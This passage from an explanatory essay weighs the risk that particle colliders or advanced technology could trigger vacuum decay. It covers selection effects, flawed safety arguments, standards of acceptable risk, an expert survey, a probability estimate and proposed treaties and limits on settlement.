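The two methods differ by less than a factor of two, which is negligible compared with the margins in the collision counts. Thomas's view seems more persuasive, but it depends on the unsettled question of whether someone who does not yet know who they are should simply adopt the known chances of an event that affects how many people will exist. Thomas acknowledges that philosophers disagree about this. For vacuum decay, Jill, the safe observer, also has to be purely imaginary, because a bubble that reached the Earth would reach Mars minutes later. Tegmark and Bostrom's method is a useful fallback for anyone who refuses to count survival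 as evidence.

Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, draws a much gloomier lesson from the anthropic shadow, arguing that survivors are likely to live in a world where a sterilising catastrophe is long overdue and an unexpectedly small human action could trigger it. The argument concerns runaway global warming and transfers poorly to vacuum decay. A false vacuum has the same chance of decaying in a given volume and time now as it had a billion years ago, because it does not build up strain as a volcano does, so its decay cannot be overdue. A small disturbance could conceivably trigger decay in some vacuums, but cosmic rays would then trigger it too, and the limits in the table would apply.

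### When the argument itself may be wrong

A bound of 10⁻²⁴ is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the statement that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A).

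Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ to the total risk, a thousand times the report's figure, so lowering that figure further would barely change the total.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious physicists also make mistakes when much is at stake. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

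Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC, taking all the feared disasters together. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, the second term must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one such safety argument in 10,000 has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15% to stay under that limit. They saw no basis for assuming such a low value and thought the assessment of the LHC's safety should not end with its safety report.

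Their best example of a flaw is the RHIC review, which ignored the selection effect. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the omission only after the collider had run for five years. If Thomas is right, the omission was not a flaw, and the mistake is in Tegmark and Bostrom's paper. Either way, capable people published a faulty argument about the end of the world, so the example still supports the general point.

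But most flaws would not lead to disaster. The factor of 30 missing from the RHIC review's figure for gold is negligible compared with a margin of about 10²⁴. An error would matter only if it were one of principle, for example if natural collisions were not equivalent to a collider's. Even then, a catastrophe would require our vacuum to be false and a collision to be capable of starting a bubble, which theory makes unlikely. Ord and colleagues accept that independent arguments reduce the danger, since all of them would have to fail. For vacuum decay, the collision count and the theory of how bubbles form are largely independent. The remaining risk is probably very small, but nobody can justify a figure like 10⁻²⁴.

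### How small a risk would have to be

Even a sound upper bound on a catastrophe's probability can be too weak, given how many people would die. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2000) proposed judging bounds by expected deaths, the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. His main example was strangelets, small lumps of strange matter that might consume the Earth. Arnon Dar and two colleagues had put the chance that RHIC would produce a dangerous one at less than 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years, and called this a safe and stringent bound. With a world population of six billion, that bound allows up to 120 expected deaths.

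The figure of 120 is an upper bound, and Kent stresses that the true risk may well be zero. But the bound is reassuring by itself only if people would accept a risk that high, and Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. Álvaro de Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent replies that risk analysts normally treat a small chance of a huge loss as at least as bad as a certain loss equal to its expected value.

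Kent took his standard from British policy on nuclear waste, which aims to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill a handful of people below about one in a million. Scaling this limit to the world's population lowers it to about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and counting the future generations who would never be born lowers it to about 10⁻²².

By this standard, Tegmark and Bostrom's bound of 10⁻¹² a year for colliders is a thousand times too high. The collision counts give much lower figures. Gold at RHIC, at about 7 × 10⁻²⁵ a year after the correction for selection, meets even the stricter limit of 10⁻²². Lead at the LHC, at roughly 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the whole programme, meets the limit of 10⁻¹⁵ but not the stricter one. Kent counted only lives on Earth, whereas a vacuum bubble would spread beyond it.

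Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a looser standard, the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent finds this unconvincing, because the fact that everyone alive will die of something would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year. A better objection to his limits is that they ignore the benefits of research, which might include a discovery that saves many lives. Kent partly agrees, but replies that benefits can justify a risk but cannot make it negligible.

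According to Kent, Busza and the other RHIC reviewers said in the first version of their paper that strangelet bounds as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed such remarks after he objected. In the revised version, they decline to say what risk would be acceptable or to weigh probability against consequences. They rely ultimately on physical theory and say that the cosmic-ray bounds on strangelets are not central to their case, because "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". That is a fair point about worst-case reasoning. Physicists can also reasonably leave the question of acceptable risk to others, but somebody then has to answer it. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought fresh authorisation on the basis of the revised paper.

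### Who should judge

The revision lends some support to Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint, in a 2008 post, that the review was meant to reassure. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, contrasted it with LA-602, a report by Manhattan Project physicists on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They argued that it could not, but admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction might be more complicated than they had assumed, and recommended further work. Yudkowsky inferred that scientists who write for the public cannot admit any uncertain danger without threatening their funding, so honest assessments of existential risk may require secrecy. In *Seq Rerun LA-602 vs. RHIC Review*, a later discussion of the post, a reader concludes that "reality must take precedence over public relations" if humanity is to avoid wiping itself out. But secrecy is a doubtful remedy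 because it would keep the result from the people who bear the risk. It may also not be why LA-602 was more candid, since a wartime weapons project had little reason to fear for its budget.

The legal scholar Eric Johnson would give courts a larger role. He observes in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) that most people qualified to assess a new collider work on it or know those who do. All five members of the group that assessed the LHC's safety came from CERN's theory division. One of them, John Ellis, later told a magazine that the reviews were "a foregone conclusion", though he added that the community was entitled to see CERN demonstrate its safety arguments. CERN's chief scientific officer told a journalist that officials had instructions to describe the probability of disaster as zero instead of very small.

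No court has ruled on whether the LHC is safe. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) describes how every lawsuit failed on jurisdictional grounds, including one that a federal court in Hawaii dismissed in 2008. CERN also has legal immunity in its host countries. Johnson thinks judges could assess such a case without mastering the physics. They could ask whether the theory behind the safety claim might be defective, whether the scientific work might contain mistakes, whether those responsible were too credulous or neglectful, and whether they had reasons to be biased. He expects courts to need such methods for other technologies, including artificially intelligent machines.

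Johnson's main example is the black-hole scenario, for which the safety case changed several times. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. By 2001 two teams had shown that the LHC might. CERN then relied on the theory that such black holes would evaporate, until doubts about that theory led it to commission further work. The argument about vacuum decay has changed much less and has used the same cosmic-ray reasoning since 1983. It is also short enough for a physicist with no connection to CERN to check, so it matters less that disinterested experts are scarce.

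## Whether advanced technology could trigger what nature has not

Neither the cosmic-ray argument nor Tegmark and Bostrom's limit covers a machine that does something nature never has. This gap worried the philosopher John Leslie. In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) wrote that even head-on collisions between cosmic rays had not reached the energies needed to start vacuum decay, but that some physicists expected people to reach them within two centuries.

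Leslie (2002), in *'Doom soon' scenarios*, saw no danger in the next decade because accelerators still fell short of cosmic-ray collisions by a factor of perhaps several million. But the physicist Steven Weinberg had written about using lasers to accelerate single particles to the Planck energy, about 10¹⁹ GeV. This is roughly the chemical energy in a full tank of petrol, and far more than any cosmic-ray collision delivers. Leslie also quoted Martin Rees, co-author of the original cosmic-ray argument, who had written of such experiments that "caution should surely be urged (if not enforced)". Leslie favoured enforcement, though he allowed that the danger might be illusory and thought biological warfare was a more likely cause of early extinction. NBC News (2018) reported that Rees conceded accelerator disasters were unlikely but still held that "given the stakes, they should not be ignored".

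In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom raised a different doubt, which seems justified for the Higgs field. He found the comparison with cosmic rays fairly reassuring, but pointed out that energy density might not be the only thing that matters and that future experiments might combine the relevant factors in new ways.

### Why more energy is not enough

Strumia calculated what it would take to push the Higgs field over its barrier, assuming that the barrier exists and peaks at a field value h_top of about 10¹⁰ GeV, as the best current measurements suggest. Two conditions have to hold. The field must exceed h_top somewhere, and the region where it does so must be wide enough to grow instead of shrinking away. The cheapest configuration that meets both has an energy E and contains a number N of Higgs bosons, the particles of the Higgs field, where roughly

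E ~ 4πh_top/√|λ| and N ~ 4π/|λ|.

Here λ is the self-coupling of the Higgs field. A numerical calculation puts the energy at about 500 joules, enough to lift a 50-kilogram weight by one metre. About 1,000 bosons have to overlap in a region about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ metres across, billions of times smaller than a proton.

The main obstacle to starting a bubble with a collision is that the number of Higgs bosons needed, N, does not depend on h_top and does not fall when each boson has more energy. A strong, smooth field consists of many particles acting in step, much as a radio wave consists of many photons. Two colliding particles could in principle carry all 500 joules, but they would almost never turn into a thousand Higgs bosons in step. Strumia finds that the probability falls roughly as e^(−N), so it is about as small as the probability of spontaneous decay.

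Earlier calculations for bubbles with thin walls gave more reason for concern. They found that the energy of a collision can reduce the exponent in the decay rate to as little as 16% of its usual value. A factor of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ would become e⁻¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁻⁶⁹, which is far larger but still negligible. The Higgs bubble does not have a thin wall, and collisions seem even less effective at producing one. Kuznetsov and Tinyakov studied a similar field numerically and found that nearly all of the suppression remained. In Strumia's simplified calculation, the energy does not help at all, because any gain in the tunnelling rate is cancelled by the difficulty of turning particles into a small bubble. That calculation assumes a particular shape for the bubble, so it supports the conclusion but does not prove it.

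Leslie was therefore right about the energies but probably wrong about the danger. The collisions that Hut and Rees counted, at 10¹¹ GeV, have about a thirtieth of the minimum energy of 3 × 10¹² GeV. But a collider that exceeded that minimum by colliding two particles at a time would still be safe, at least as far as the Higgs field is concerned.

The same result limits how much reassurance cosmic rays can give. Strumia finds that collisions of many ultra-high-energy cosmic rays at one point have never occurred, so the cosmic-ray record is not evidence that a machine able to bring a thousand Higgs bosons together in the right way would be safe.

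*Destroying the universe*, a 2026 post by the LessWrong user djbinder, describes the obstacles to building such a machine. Higgs bosons are very hard to make and decay almost at once. A thousand of them would have to converge as a single coordinated wave, but making them would produce far more debris, which would probably ruin the wave. Cruder methods fail for other reasons. A hot fireball contains plenty of particles, but heat also strengthens the barrier to vacuum decay. Dense matter works against the change because particles get their mass from the Higgs field, so a stronger field would make them heavier. djbinder concludes that the known forces don't provide the tools to trigger vacuum decay.

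### Whether tiny black holes would help

Bubbles in a fizzy drink form on the side of the bottle, where the surface supplies part of the bubble's boundary. A tiny black hole might similarly help a vacuum bubble form. Black holes also give off heat, known as Hawking radiation, and smaller ones are hotter. One at the temperature corresponding to h_top would weigh about a kilogram.

Physicists disagree about whether tiny black holes would make the vacuum much less stable. Ruth Gregory and her co-authors argue that they would. Strumia, Shkerin and Sibiryakov, and most recently Geller and Telem (2026) argue that decay would remain exponentially rare. Strumia compares the situation to decay in a hot fireball. djbinder gives the sceptics an 80% chance of being right, but admits to lacking the expertise to assess the arguments in detail.

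Black holes lose mass as they radiate, so any light ones that formed in the early universe would have shrunk through the sizes that Gregory's group considers dangerous. If astronomers found a population of such black holes evaporating, our survival would settle the dispute by showing that they do not trigger vacuum decay. Astronomers have not confirmed any, and there may never have been any.

Nobody could make one soon either. The most direct way is to collide particles at the Planck energy or above, a hundred million times the energy of the collisions that Hut and Rees counted. With existing acceleration methods, that would take a machine thousands of light-years long.

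### What physicists think

In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) surveyed specialists on the question. They invited 105 researchers and 20 replied, 17 of whom had published on vacuum decay. The average probability they gave that our vacuum is metastable was 45.6%, but their answers varied widely. Seven answered between 70% and 95%, seven answered 10% or less, and six chose 50%, often to say that nobody can know.

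The second question was how likely it is that "arbitrarily advanced technology" could reliably induce decay, on purpose or by accident, if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven of the 20 respondents answered 0%, and five answered between 90% and 100%.

The paper gives the mean answer to this question as 18.8%, which cannot be right. It reports five answers of at least 90%, one of 50% and one of 10%, and these alone bring the mean of the 20 answers to at least 25.5%. The reported standard deviation of 42 percentage points is also too large for a mean of 18.8%, because 20 answers between 0% and 100% with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above about 40 points. A mean of around 27% would fit both the individual answers and the standard deviation.

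The respondents' reasons are more useful than their mean answer. Four who answered 0% argued that if anything could induce decay, the hot early universe or its long later history would have done so already. This argument is good for two-particle collisions but weak for a thousand coordinated bosons, which heat would almost never produce by chance. There is also no direct evidence that the early universe was hot enough. The abundances of the lightest elements confirm temperatures of only a few thousandths of a GeV, though most physicists assume that it was once far hotter. Two others said that an experiment would act only locally, but a bubble that started locally would then spread.

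The five at the other end argued that a sufficiently motivated civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow. With arbitrarily advanced technology assumed in the question, this is nearly true by definition. They also overlooked that a state can be physically possible even though no sequence of steps leads to it.

The wording may have pushed people towards the extremes. Because the question says "reliably", somebody who thought one attempt in a million would succeed could fairly answer 0%. Selection is also a problem, because some physicists declined to take part for fear that the media would present the results as evidence against current experiments. Stone and colleagues suspect that the same fear led some respondents to give low answers. They say their results do not represent the field and have no bearing on the safety of existing or planned colliders.

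### An estimate and its inputs

djbinder puts the chance that an advanced civilisation could deliberately trigger vacuum decay at around 25%. The estimate covers decay through the Higgs field and decay through some other lower vacuum that a theory of quantum gravity might allow. String theory, the best-known candidate for such a theory, seems to predict a vast number of vacua, almost all of them metastable.

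| Question | djbinder's probability | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do the true values of the Standard Model's parameters make our vacuum false? | 90% | Measurements, plus judgement about their errors |
| Does that prediction hold at untested energies? | 80% | Judgement, from the lack of signs of new physics |
| Could a civilisation build the Higgs configuration directly? | 10% | Judgement |
| Do tiny black holes trigger Higgs decay? | 20% | Judgement on a dispute among specialists |
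| Could a civilisation make such black holes? | 30% | Judgement |
| Does quantum gravity allow a lower vacuum? | 80% | Judgement, from theory and indirect evidence |
| Could a civilisation trigger decay to it? | 20% | A guess, by djbinder's own account |

Multiplying the first two figures gives about a 70% chance that the Higgs field makes our vacuum false. The black-hole method has a 6% chance (0.2 × 0.3) and the direct method 10%, which together give about 15%. Multiplying this by 70% gives a little over 10% for decay through the Higgs field. For quantum gravity, the chance is 16% (0.8 × 0.2). If the Higgs and quantum-gravity routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 25%.

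Only the first input rests mainly on measurement. The least certain input, the final 20%, affects the total most, and it concerns a process that, as far as djbinder knows, nobody has studied in detail. Raising it to 50% brings the total to about 46%, while dividing the 20% and the other two engineering chances by ten lowers the total to about 3%. It is also doubtful that the two kinds of decay are independent, since both might depend on mastering collisions at the Planck energy, and any such overlap lowers the total.

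The estimate is still useful as a record of where the uncertainty lies and how much weight people give to methods that nobody has thought of. djbinder calls the direct method basically impossible to engineer but still gives it a 10% chance, which is reasonable for a claim about what no civilisation will ever manage. In a later post, *(Don’t fear) the strangelet*, djbinder (2026) sums up the result by calling the universe "unlikely to be intentionally destroyable", though a reader could as easily call a one in four chance alarming.

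### Treaties and limits on settlement

The Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb proposed a "Planck Collider Treaty" in Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe*. The treaty would forbid civilisations throughout our part of the universe from colliding particles at the Planck energy, much as the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bound governments on Earth. Loeb thinks better acceleration methods could shrink the collider needed to reach that energy from 10,000 light-years to about the size of the Oort cloud, the shell of comets around the solar system, so a civilisation might build one around its own star. In the long run, he thinks the treaty would be needed only among the nearest galaxies, because the accelerating expansion of the universe will carry all the others out of range.

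Loeb assumes that such collisions can trigger decay. Strumia's result counts against this for the Higgs field, but nobody knows whether it is true for other fields. The treaty would also require that other civilizations exist and make contact, and it would be unusually hard to enforce. A nuclear test leaves evidence and survivors who can respond, whereas the first sign of a violation that triggered decay would arrive with the bubble. Inspectors would therefore have to find the collider before anyone switched it on, though a machine that size would be hard to hide.

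djbinder draws a conclusion about humanity's own expansion. If any sufficiently advanced civilisation could trigger decay, then every independent settlement would be one more group able to destroy the rest, and letting anyone settle anywhere without rules would be unwise. The motive need not be malice. Strumia speculates about controlling a vacuum bubble in order to extract energy from it, and an attempt at that could go wrong.

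The overall risk depends heavily on how many independent groups could trigger decay. If each of 1,000 civilisations has a 1% chance of ever doing so, the chance that none does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

But a bubble can't reach everything, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating and even light that leaves our galaxy now will never get beyond a certain distance. In djbinder's simplest model, settlers spread at the speed of light and trigger decay in some galaxies as soon as they arrive. A bubble that starts here at the outset eventually destroys every galaxy within that distance. One that starts halfway out also starts later, so it reaches only half as far and destroys one eighth of them. Averaged over all starting points, a bubble destroys one in 20 of these galaxies.

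If the expected number of bubbles is 1, about 95% of the galaxies survive. The share falls to 64% with 10 expected bubbles and 11% with 100. The survivors are mostly at the frontier, where bubbles cannot catch up, and galaxies near the starting point are the least likely to survive. With 10 expected bubbles, our own galaxy has a 29% chance of surviving.

These figures depend on very fast settlement. If a newly settled galaxy needed a million years before it could trigger decay, settlers would have to travel at more than 99.99% of the speed of light for the frontier to stay ahead of the bubbles. At lower speeds, every settled galaxy is within reach of some bubble, and the surviving share falls exponentially as the number of bubbles grows.

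So Leslie was right that colonies within our galaxy would offer no protection, but very distant ones might. On this model, people who stay at home have a strong reason to want control over what settlers build. They have a much weaker reason to prevent settlement, because a civilisation confined to one galaxy could lose everything to a single bubble of its own making. Refusing to expand would also be no defence against vacuum decay triggered by aliens, which Bostrom counts among the ways a future intergalactic civilisation might end.

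Although the premises are uncertain, even a 3% chance that anyone with enough technology could destroy most of the reachable universe would justify some light precautions, but not burdensome ones. A government able to police every galaxy would itself be dangerous, and Bostrom lists a repressive world government as another existential risk. Rules aimed at a few enormous machines would be easier to defend than rules about who may travel where.

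There is also time to learn more. Theorists should be able to settle the dispute about black holes, and better measurements of the top quark, perhaps in the early 2030s, could show whether the Standard Model makes our vacuum false. The questions about quantum gravity account for most of the estimate, however, and djbinder sees little prospect of resolving them soon. Waiting also has a drawback because, according to Bostrom, a race to colonise space could be difficult or impossible to stop once it began. Any rules would therefore have to be in place before the first settlers left for other galaxies, possibly before anyone knew whether the rules were necessary.
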